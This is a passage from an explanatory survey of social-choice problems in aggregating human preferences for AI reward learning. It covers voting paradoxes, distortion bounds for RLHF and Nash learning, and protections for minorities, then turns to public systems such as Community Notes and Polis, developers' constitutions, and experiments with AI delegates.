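The result assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every answer. It also depends on which answers the developer compares. Nobody ranks C first, but without it A would beat B by 55 to 45. If A and B are equally common among the answers that raters see, B wins only when C makes up more than 10% of them. Language models often write many slightly different versions of one answer, so chance differences in which versions are sampled can change the winner. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but the developer then has to define what counts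 as a near-duplicate.

Data cleaning can also change the winner. Many developers replace the votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before they fit the reward. A wins both of its majority contests, so this step puts A first with the same 100 raters. Ranking answers by how many majority contests they win is called the Copeland rule.

No voting rule avoids all such problems. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that if there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, no rule for producing a collective ranking can at once respect unanimous preferences, ignore other options when it ranks A against B, and avoid making one person a dictator. The Borda count doesn't ignore other options, which is why C can affect how it ranks A against B.

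B may still be a good choice. Everyone ranks it first or second, while 45 people rank A last, so the Borda count treats the minority better here than majority rule would. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and that its critics think it rewards blandness.

### How strength of preference enters

Inconsistent choices show to some extent how much raters care, which a ranking doesn't. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A by 0.2 points and 40% prefer answer B by 2 points. If everyone always picks their favourite, A wins 60 to 40. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, raters who prefer A pick it only 55% of the time, while those who prefer B pick it 88% of the time. B then wins about 62% of comparisons, and it is also the better answer on average, by 0.68 points.

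This works only while raters are inconsistent enough. If the gaps are ten times as large, 2 points and 20 points, A's supporters pick A 88% of the time. B's supporters pick B almost every time, but they can't go above 100%. A now wins 53% of comparisons, although B's average advantage has grown to 6.8 points.

The pooled votes can't reveal this. A would also win 53% of comparisons if everyone preferred it by 0.11 points, and then it would be the right choice for everybody. Halpern and colleagues explain that populations with different average preferences can produce identical votes unless the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with its lead.

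More information about each rater helps. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population, and the time someone takes to choose can indicate how much they care. Systems that fit personal weights already collect several comparisons from each person and record who made them, but pooling the comparisons into one reward discards that record.

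### One set of weights for everyone

Shenfeld and colleagues, like Bose and colleagues, learn a common basis in which an answer's value to person u is w_u · φ. In 2024, Luise Ge and colleagues asked what happens when everyone's preferences have this form but the developer fits a single list of weights, θ, to all the choices. They called this setting linear social choice. It represents both the voters and the collective decision as lists of weights on the shared features.

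They tested the resulting reward against two principles. Unanimity requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Majority consistency requires an answer that beats every rival in a majority vote to come first. The Borda example violates majority consistency, because A beats both rivals in majority votes but loses the Borda count. Ge and colleagues proved that a linear reward can also violate unanimity, which a Borda count never does.

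An invented example shows how. Of 100 raters, 80 like long answers and 20 like short ones. They all value sources slightly, so length decides unless two answers are equally long. Everyone compares every pair of these four answers:

| Words | Sources | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 10 | 2.11 |

All 100 raters prefer the 200-word answer with a source to the one without, but the reward ranks them the other way round. The best fit adds 0.84 points for every hundred words and subtracts 0.04 points for every source. The 400-word answer beats each of the others by 80 to 20, the same margin by which the 200-word answers beat the shortest one. If the score depended only on length, the model would predict a much larger lead for the longest answer over the shortest. The fit corrects for this by penalising the longest answer's ten sources.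 The unanimous vote favours a positive weight on sources, but it has little influence because those two answers differ by only one source.

Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have shown the same failure in more flexible reward models. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) lists Bradley–Terry fitting as respecting unanimity, but this is true only if each answer's score can be set independently of the others.

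Ge and colleagues proposed one repair, a version of the Copeland rule that considers only rankings that respect unanimity and that some linear reward can produce. It satisfies both principles, but it isn't differentiable, so developers can't simply add it to ordinary training, which improves a model through many small adjustments. An and colleagues proposed a smooth approximation of the Copeland rule and tested it on synthetic data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy showed that reweighting the comparisons in Bradley–Terry training can also enforce both principles.

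However, majority consistency does little for a minority. In the Borda example, a reward that satisfied it would rank A first for all 100 raters, including the 45 who rank A last.

### How much welfare a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage as distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average welfare and the welfare a rule achieves. They put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with c times the difference in utility in place of the difference in scores. People choose more consistently when c is larger. In the case above where A wins 53% of comparisons, c is 20, 60% of people value A at 0.1 and B at 0, and 40% value B at 1 and A at 0. Choosing A gives an average welfare of 0.06 and choosing B gives 0.40, so the ratio is 6.7.

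Some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{c}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-c}}{1-e^{-c}}$$

| c | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

Oddly, more consistent raters make the guarantee worse, because their choices carry less information about how much they care.

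Gölz and colleagues proved that a method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this lowest value. Without fitting a reward, it looks for a distribution over answers that no other distribution would beat on average in the raters' comparisons. If one answer beats all the others, Nash learning always gives that answer. If no answer does because the majority's preferences form a cycle, it mixes several answers.

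RLHF does worse, even without the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Its distortion is then at least about c, which is roughly twice the minimum when c is large, and at most on the order of c². If the model has to stay close to its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with c, and it has no limit if the developer chooses the two answers in each pair in a correlated way.

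### The dispute over RLHF

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that exponential losses come from a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the model gives before RLHF, and that disagreement among raters isn't enough to cause them. They analyse a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to c × B, where B limits how far the two distributions of answers differ. If no answer is more than 20 times as common in one as in the other, B is the logarithm of 20, or about 3. Without a mismatch, the distortion is at most proportional to c, which no method can beat by more than a constant factor.

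The Borda example suggests why a mismatch matters. B scores high because it beats C. If raters often see C but the chatbot hardly ever writes it, B's reward is raised by comparisons with an answer that users would almost never receive.

The two papers, which share an author, Nika Haghtalab, are compatible. Gölz and colleagues look for the worst combination of raters, comparisons and starting model, while Oko and colleagues calculate how the loss changes when the comparisons resemble the model's own answers. A developer can increase that resemblance by collecting new comparisons of the current model's answers instead of reusing old ones. A lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. That makes RLHF easier to defend as a way to raise average welfare, but a minority can still be badly served when the average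 is high.

### Limits that depend on the number of dimensions

Older theorems on distortion give limits that rise with the number of options, so they are almost useless for chatbots, which have a practically infinite number of possible answers. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) gives limits that depend on the number of dimensions, d, instead. It constructs a rule that picks an answer partly at random and has a distortion of at most 2√d. With 25 dimensions the limit is 10, however many answers there are. For rules that use no randomness, distortion grows at least as fast as d².

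These limits apply even to perfectly consistent raters, for whom the minimum that Gölz and colleagues calculate becomes infinite. The results differ because the papers make different assumptions about how little a person can value their favourite answer. Gölz and colleagues allow someone to value their favourite at 0.001 and everything else at 0, and still cast the same vote as a person who values it at 1. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik require each person's weights to be nonnegative and sum to one, and they assume that the available answers are varied enough to match any voter's weights. Everyone therefore values their favourite at 1/d or more, where d is the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions that is at least 0.1, so every vote represents some minimum amount of welfare.

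A small common basis gives a better guarantee, but the guarantee covers only the welfare that the basis can express. If some people want sources and no dimension measures sources, the distortion doesn't include their loss.

### What each rule gives a minority

The Borda example can show how differently the rules treat a minority. Suppose the 55 raters value A at 1, B at 0.6 and C at 0, and the 45 value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0, so that B is a compromise. In a second case with only two answers, 60% of people value the first at 1 and the second at 0, and the other 40% value them the opposite way. The table gives each group's average welfare.

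| Rule | Compromise: 55% group | Compromise: 45% group | No compromise: 60% group | No compromise: 40% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Nash learning | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Max-min | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A separate answer for each group | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Nash learning has the best guarantee for average welfare, but it gives both minorities nothing. The Borda count benefits a minority only if the minority likes the majority's second choice.

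Max-min training makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a version for chatbots, MaxMin-RLHF, which searches the data for groups with different preferences. In the compromise case, the max-min solution is to give A 29% of the time and B 71%. The solution doesn't depend on group size, so a minority of 1% would also get 0.50 in the case without a compromise. The rule also requires comparing welfare between groups. If one group's scores are low whatever the chatbot does, the rule may greatly reduce everyone else's welfare for a tiny improvement in that group's. Minimising the largest reconstruction error in PCA can have a similar effect.

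A harm floor is a milder form of protection. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, maximise total welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a chosen minimum, such as the welfare they would get if the system picked answers at random. They prove that the solution is the same as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. They tested this on 2,387 raters from the Community Alignment data, using 15 interpretable dimensions. Maximising total welfare, using an ordinary pooled reward and following a random dictatorship each left some raters worse off than picking answers at random. The floor protected these raters, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. A few people with unusual preferences accounted for most of this drop.

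Random dictatorship means picking one rater at random and giving that person's favourite answer, so each group gets its way in proportion to its size. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues show that a single model can have the same average effect on everyone as this lottery. They also show that a pooled reward comes close to the same result if raters are consistent, each rater judges the same share of every kind of question, and the model chooses between answers with the probabilities it has fitted. If raters split 70–30, the model's answers then split 70–30 too. The last step of RLHF usually destroys this proportionality because it pushes the model towards the higher-scoring answer.

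Training several rewards can also preserve the split. Halpern and colleagues' method fits a small set of rewards whose combined choices match the observed shares of votes, without first sorting the raters into groups. The company can then show several answers, pick one reward at random, or let the user choose.

A system with information about its users can give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) does this for groups that the developer names in advance. The groups may overlap, so one person can count as young, rural and a nurse. Training a separate model for every combination of 20 labels could require about a million models. The paper's algorithm instead learns one model that uses all the labels, and with enough data it gives every named group the best guarantee that Gölz and colleagues found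 for the whole population. The error for a group depends on how many of its members are in the sample. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a sample of 10,000 raters will include only about 100 of its members.

The guarantee is much stronger for groups whose members agree. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the model is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1 (no loss). But, as in fair PCA, a minority that the developer hasn't named gets no guarantee of its own.

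### Raters who misreport

So far we have assumed that raters are honest, but in the Borda example the 55 people who prefer A can gain by lying. If 36 of them claim to prefer C to B, B drops from 145 points to 109, and A wins with 110. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three options can win and people may have any ranking, every rule that picks a definite winner either makes one person a dictator or sometimes rewards lying.

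Random dictatorship avoids this, since a rater who might be picked can only lose by misreporting their favourite. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues show that holding a separate vote on each choice between two answers also makes honesty each rater's best strategy. These votes count only which answer a rater prefers, so nobody gains by exaggerating.

Ignoring strength of preference can lead to choices that are worse on average. Suppose nine people in ten prefer A by 1 point and the tenth prefers B by 10. B is slightly better on average, but a random dictatorship chooses A 90% of the time. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues prove that such losses can be arbitrarily large. But in the model of Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, where everyone values some answer at 1/d or more and none at more than 1, the distortion of random dictatorship is at most of the order of d³.

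Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues proposed another defence, which is to estimate each rater's weights separately and combine them with a median. This makes the method approximately proof against lying. Suppose five raters have length weights of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Both the mean and the median are 1. If the last rater pretends to have a weight of 30, the mean rises to 6.4 but the median stays at 1. However, a median doesn't protect a minority. If 60% of raters have a weight of 1 and 40% have a weight of −1, the median is 1, and it would be 1 even if the minority cared far more.

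### Richer features and circular majorities

Dong and colleagues show that when a basis leaves out what some people want, adding dimensions may not improve a single reward. They divide the reward's error into two parts. Embedding loss comes from features that don't distinguish between answers, and agreement cost comes from pooled preferences that no single score can reproduce. Richer features reduce the embedding loss, but they can raise the agreement cost by revealing disagreements that coarser features had hidden.

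If three raters have the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A single reward that reproduced these votes would have to score A 0.69 points above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible. The best single reward scores A, B and C equally and predicts 50% for every pair.

Now suppose the features can't distinguish A from C. On average, B wins half its comparisons with them, so the circle disappears and giving everything an equal score perfectly fits what the features can detect. The model makes the same predictions as before, but its error, which was all agreement cost with full features, is now all embedding loss.

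Dong and colleagues measured both parts on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers. As they added dimensions, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. A reward can always ignore the additional features, so the best possible fit can't get worse. The increase in the total at high dimensions therefore doesn't prove that a richer basis is harmful. It probably comes from how the researchers fitted or restricted the rewards.

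The loss from combining raters arises only because one score has to serve everybody. Each of the three raters has a consistent ranking, which personal weights on a rich enough basis could express. Adding dimensions therefore lets a system with personal weights represent individual rankings better, provided there is enough data to fit the added dimensions. If the company then has to choose one answer for all three raters, their majority preferences still form a circle.

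In 1948, the economist Duncan Black showed that majority preferences can't form a circle among an odd number of voters if the options lie on a single line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their ideal. If raters disagreed only about the ideal length of an answer, for example, their majority preferences would be consistent. With two or more dimensions, circles become possible.

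### Worst cases and typical data

A worst-case theorem covers every population its assumptions allow, including ones that may not exist. As An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, such guarantees usually don't account for how real data are distributed, so they can rule out methods that would work well in practice.

The few tests on real preferences suggest smaller losses. Brodkey and colleagues took people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one comparison per person from them. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group, meaning that the best single choice for that group would have given it 28% more welfare. Their own method reduced the distortion to 1.08. Having only four coffees to choose from left little room for large losses.

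Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik used film ratings and opinions on abortion to calculate the largest loss consistent with real people's preferences. The calculated loss fell as they added dimensions, although their theoretical limit rises with the number of dimensions. More dimensions allow more extreme populations in principle, but fewer of those populations were consistent with these rankings.

Random dictatorship fails when a few people with very strong preferences oppose a majority that hardly cares. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues looked for this pattern in four data sets, covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and didn't find it in any of them. For kidneys and food, people mostly agreed about which considerations should count in favour of an option but weighted them differently. For trolley problems and chatbot answers, people often wanted opposite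 things, but random dictatorship still lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare.

These results depend on how the researchers measured welfare. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues inferred it from choices, using features that may leave out what some raters cared about, and they don't claim that 15 dimensions are enough. The coffee ratings measure welfare more directly, but adding them up assumes that an 8 from one person means as much as an 8 from another. If members of a minority use the scale more cautiously than others, the total will understate their losses.

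## Observations of systems in public use

Several websites have placed real users on common axes, which shows how such methods behave outside theorems and experiments. One of the earliest of these sites recommended jokes.

### Two axes for jokes

*Eigentaste* (Goldberg, Roeder and colleagues, 2000) describes the method behind Jester, a website where visitors rated jokes from −10 to 10. Every visitor first rated the same ten jokes. This gave the researchers a complete table of ratings, like the invented one with Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan, and they applied PCA to it. They kept two axes, which accounted for nearly half of the variance. Their program then divided the plane into rectangles, with smaller ones near the centre, where most people lay. For each new visitor, it looked up which of the other 90 jokes people in the same rectangle had liked best.

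In tests on users who had played no part in finding the axes, Eigentaste's predicted ratings were off by an average of 3.7 points on the 20-point scale. Predicting the overall average for each joke gave an error of 4.1 points, and Goldberg and colleagues estimate that random guesses with a realistic spread would be off by 5.6 points. Most of the improvement over guessing therefore came from knowing which jokes were popular, and the personal axes added only a little, as they did in the experiments with chatbot answers. Comparing a visitor with the 80 most similar earlier users was as accurate as Eigentaste but took about a hundred times as long. Lemire (2005) reports that, with the same ratings, a version of Eigentaste that adjusts for how each person uses the scale did 20% better than the original.

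The axes also depended on the choice of jokes. Goldberg and colleagues took the first 40 from friends and newsgroups and tried to avoid highly offensive ones, so Jester could learn little about who enjoys offensive humour. That hardly matters on a joke website, where a bad recommendation only wastes a minute of one person's time.

### A score for notes that both camps like

Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, has to make one decision for everybody. Users write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note publicly if "enough contributors from different points of view" rate it as helpful. It never asks contributors about their politics. Instead, it infers their points of view from their ratings, using this formula:

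$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The predicted rating of note n by rater u is the sum of four parts. μ is the overall mean, i_u is the rater's leniency and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The last part is the product of the rater's position, f_u, and the note's position, f_n, on a single axis. It is positive if the rater and note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

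The product f_u f_n is a common basis with one dimension. A system like Jester would use it to find what suits each person. Community Notes uses it to discount support that comes from one side, and bases its decision mainly on i_n.

Suppose 80 raters have position +1 and 20 have position −1, all are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and the overall mean is 0.2. Everyone in the large camp finds note A helpful and nobody in the small camp does. In each camp, 40% rate note B helpful and 60% rate it somewhat helpful.

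| | Average in the large camp | Average in the small camp | Average of all ratings | Helpfulness (i_n) | Position (f_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 |

Note A has the higher average rating, but note B has the higher helpfulness score. The formula reproduces A's ratings exactly, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 in the large camp and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 in the small one. The size of the camps makes no difference here, so a majority can't publish a note just by outnumbering the other side.

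According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note must have a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a position between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass some further checks. Note A meets neither the helpfulness nor the position requirement.

The example leaves out a penalty that pulls every score towards zero. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as starting each note with about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. With 20 real ratings, note B would score 0.35 and remain unpublished. With 40, it would score 0.41 and pass. The penalty protects the system from publishing a note because of a few lucky or coordinated ratings, but it can also cause above-average ratings to lower a note's score. If five more people from both camps then rated note B "somewhat helpful", which is better than the average rating of 0.2, its score would drop to just below 0.40 and it would fail again.

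### Accurate notes that arrive late

The published notes seem mostly reliable. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. He also cites estimates from other studies that notes reduce the resharing of misleading posts by 45–62%.

The larger problem is that X publishes only about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. By then, a post has usually had about 80% of its engagement. If a note halves the resharing that follows it but arrives after 80% of the resharing has happened, it prevents only a tenth of the total.

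In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that 93.1% of the false posts it examined about the US midterm elections had no Community Note (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). The formula isn't necessarily to blame in each case, because a post can also lack a note if nobody writes a good one.

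X has tried to publish notes faster without having to withdraw them soon afterward. Its documentation, updated in March 2025, describes a wait of at least 30 minutes for every successful note, and up to three hours if a statistical model predicts that the note will lose its status. Since July 2025, outside developers have been able to submit notes written by AI, which people rate like any others. Late that year, X added a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, X's owner, said in July 2026 that X would message users about posts that receive a note.

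X publishes its ratings and its code, so anyone can observe how X's rule treats millions of notes. Learning what would have happened under a different rule is much harder. Laprevotte tried to do so by replaying the ratings of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. The alternative rule publishes a note if the evidence from its raters is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for several notes X has already published. It would have published 75.4% of the notes that X published, typically about an hour earlier, and 35,945 notes that X did not. Raters chosen by sampling found these additional notes about as helpful as the notes that only X published.

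However, the replay had to use ratings people gave under X's own rule. If those 35,945 notes had appeared, more people would have seen and rated them, and some ratings might have been reversed. Writers might have produced different notes, and groups that coordinate their ratings might have changed tactics. Only an experiment that assigned the rules at random could include these reactions.

### Disputes that one axis misses

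Two people can vote for the same party and still disagree about whether to trust health agencies or official statistics. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested whether a single axis can describe such disputes. They refitted the basic formula to 212.9 million ratings, then repeated the test with different numbers of axes and measured how well each version predicted ratings left out of the fitting. The error was 0.377 with no axis, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The second axis therefore captures a real pattern in the ratings, but the third adds almost nothing.

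They used prediction error because explained variance can be high even when there is no pattern to find. When they shuffled the ratings at random, the second axis still accounted for half of the variation in the notes' positions.

The first axis separates topics such as immigration and elections, and Andreou and Sirivianos interpret it as left against right. Notes about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine are the most extreme on the second axis, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

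Under the present rule, a second axis would not change the outcome for these notes. Suppose that half of the left and half of the right trust institutions, and that everyone who does finds a note helpful while nobody else does. With the overall mean of 0.2 from the earlier example, a model with one axis gives the note a position of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.3, so it looks like a mediocre note that nobody feels strongly about. A model with two axes shows that half the raters find it excellent and the other half useless, but its helpfulness is still 0.3. Andreou and Sirivianos also found in the real data that these notes had low helpfulness scores with either one axis or two.

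The second axis lets the system describe raters more fully, but X would still have to decide how to use that information. Requiring agreement across both divides would block more notes than the current rule does. Accepting agreement across either divide would publish more notes, including some that one political camp rejects.

The main divide also varies between countries. *Two Fault Lines* cites a study of 13 countries in which X's axis mostly followed left and right, and partly hostility to elites. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) found that the main division among German Twitter users was between the establishment and populists, with most supporters of the Left party and of the far-right AfD on the same side. In France, *Your most telling friends* (2021) found a second axis that followed attitudes to European integration. Both studies used people's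 connections to politicians rather than their ratings of notes, so the axes of Community Notes may differ. But if the system placed German raters on a left–right axis, a note that supporters of both the Left party and the AfD liked would seem to bridge a divide, even if they liked it because both groups distrust the government.

Smaller language communities have a shortage of raters. X published 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes. Andreou and Sirivianos estimate that the Greek figure would be 11.7% if Greek notes had as many ratings as others. Of the ten language groups they examined, only Hindi remained below the overall rate after this adjustment.

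The method is nonetheless spreading to more countries. Meta adopted X's open-source algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025, and in September 2026 it announced tests in 16 Latin American countries. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, warned that notes are not a sufficient replacement for professional fact-checkers (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026). Meta's figures make it hard to judge the results. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that Meta's 1.4 million contributors in the United States have produced only about 0.036 published notes each.

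### Statements that every group accepts

Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations, looks for agreement without defining opinion groups in advance. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. They can't reply to each other, which prevents arguments. The software turns the votes into a table of 1, −1 and 0, fills the gaps with averages, and uses PCA to place the participants on a plane. It then sorts people who are close together into groups, usually two to five.

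To find statements that all the groups accept, Polis calculates

$$\text{consensus} = \prod_g \frac{1+A_g}{2+N_g}$$

Here N_g is the number of people in group g who voted on the statement and A_g is the number who agreed. Each fraction is roughly the share of the group that agrees, and the formula multiplies these shares together. Suppose there are two groups, one of 900 people and one of 100, and everybody votes on two statements:

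| | Agreement in the group of 900 | Agreement in the group of 100 | Agreement overall | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 0.20 |
| Statement 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

Statement 1 would easily win an ordinary vote, but statement 2 has the higher consensus score because the small group counts as much as the large one. This protects only minorities that the software identifies as groups. People whose disagreement lies outside the two axes will be scattered among the groups, where they cast a small share of the votes.

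The best-known use was in Taiwan in 2015, when the government and volunteers from a civic technology movement asked the public how to regulate Uber. Participants first split into supporters and opponents of the company. As they wrote more statements, the two sides agreed on several practical points, such as insurance for passengers and fair competition with taxis. The government included some of these points in new rules for app-based taxis the following year. It is unclear whether it would have written similar rules anyway, since insurance and licences are obvious subjects for any transport ministry.

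Critics point out that the participants were volunteers who had heard about the process, and that the results did not bind the government, which later used the process less often. The organisers also influence the outcome when they write the first statements and remove unsuitable ones. Vague statements also have an advantage, because nearly everyone can agree that rules should be fair while disagreeing about what "fair" means.

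### Who decides for AI assistants

A rule of this kind could also apply to chatbots. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that an answer on a controversial topic should have equal approval from all sides, at the highest level possible. If 80% of one side and 40% of the other say that an answer fairly includes their view, an answer with 60% approval on both sides would be better. Developers would still need to decide which sides to ask.

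The leading developers' own documents describe a different arrangement, in which training relies heavily on written principles. Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 as "constitutional AI". People compared answers for helpfulness, while an AI model compared them for harmlessness by choosing the answer that better fitted a written principle. Anthropic then trained one reward model on both sets of comparisons. In January 2026, it published a much longer constitution for Claude, which gives reasons for its principles. Claude models use this constitution to write training examples and to rank possible answers.

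OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, which also sets out whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, a business customer and a user give conflicting ones. OpenAI has trained its reasoning models on the text of its safety rules and used another model to grade their answers against those rules. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes rewards that combine a model trained on human preferences with a "critic", an AI model that grades answers against written criteria.

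These arrangements shift influence from raters to the people who write the principles. A rater who dislikes an answer affects one comparison among many thousands, while someone who writes a principle affects every comparison in which the AI model applies it. Disagreement among raters also matters less, because a written rule usually settles the question before anyone compares answers. A principle can protect a minority that would be outvoted every time, but only if its writers think of that minority.

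Some developers have therefore asked the public about the principles themselves. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used the Polis software to consult about 1,000 Americans, who contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis identified two groups that agreed on most things. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support in both groups into a "public constitution". This overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own constitution and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic left out statements that divided the groups, so the method did not resolve those disagreements.

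Anthropic then trained one small model on the public constitution and another on its own constitution. The two were about equally capable, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in a standard test. Few developers have compared how two sets of principles affect otherwise similar models. The consultation affected Anthropic's product much less. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the consultation, which encourages respect for disability rights.

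OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to develop ways of consulting the public. In August 2025, it published the results of a survey in which more than 1,000 people from many countries judged answers to questions about values. Their judgments mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI made some changes to the spec and rejected or postponed others. Both companies kept the final decision, and neither consultation was large enough to show much about the views of small minorities.

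The results also depend on which public a company consults. Dai describes polls in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A company that asked only its users could find wide support for its principles and miss the objections of other people its products affect.

### AI delegates

Even willing participants have little time for consultations. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could take part on people's behalf. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, registered their hypotheses and methods in advance and published the results in November. Their 746 participants matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each took part in three processes, in random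 order, to divide a budget between four priorities on an AI safety issue such as privacy.

In one process, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in the same kind of discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the participant, read four invented interviews and wrote the budget alone. Participants rated their satisfaction with the three processes at 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of 10, in that order.

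Anthis and colleagues report that delegates closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and taking part in person, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% figure comes from a questionnaire after each process. When participants compared the three processes directly, delegates closed a little over half of the gap (0.8 of 1.5 points). Participants mostly felt that their delegates had represented them accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of their preference for speaking themselves. Some complained of having no control over the discussion. Participants also changed their minds slightly more when they spoke for themselves, shifting their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 when a delegate spoke for them.

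The trial is good evidence that people find such delegates acceptable, but weaker evidence that delegates can settle disagreements fairly. Each discussion involved only one real person, so nobody had to accept a budget that another participant's agent had won at their expense.

Another experiment in the same study shows how that could happen. Anthis and colleagues randomly varied the agents' instructions in 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people, and measured how close the final budget came to what each person wanted. Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their demands in numbers. They also had more influence if they spoke later. Influence varied by AI model too, and Claude Opus 5 had the most of the five tested. Two people with equally strong preferences could therefore have unequal influence because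 one wrote better instructions or had access to a better model. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but have not yet tested whether this would make influence more equal.

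## Philosophical arguments about fair representation

Researchers can test whether limiting how often AI delegates speak makes their influence more equal, and they can measure which dimensions of a common basis predict raters' choices. But they cannot determine from data how equal influence should be, whether those dimensions should guide a system, or whose wants should prevail in a conflict, because these are moral questions.

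### From what raters choose to what a system should do

Even if 21 categories explained nearly all of people's choices between chatbot answers, concluding that a chatbot should do well on them would require a further premise, that a chatbot should give people what they choose. No number of votes can establish that premise. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, attributes this gap between evidence and conclusion to the distinction between facts and values. What people do and believe is a fact, but they can be mistaken about what they ought to do. Even a system that learns only from behaviour depends on earlier moral decisions, such as whether to learn from people who behave badly.

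The developer can reply that the premise is modest, since giving people answers of the length they like needs no more justification than asking guests how they take their coffee. This is convincing for length and tone, but much less so for refusals or medical advice. Explained variance is also a poor guide to importance. People may differ far more about length than about whether an answer should mention a fatal drug interaction, even though the warning matters more.

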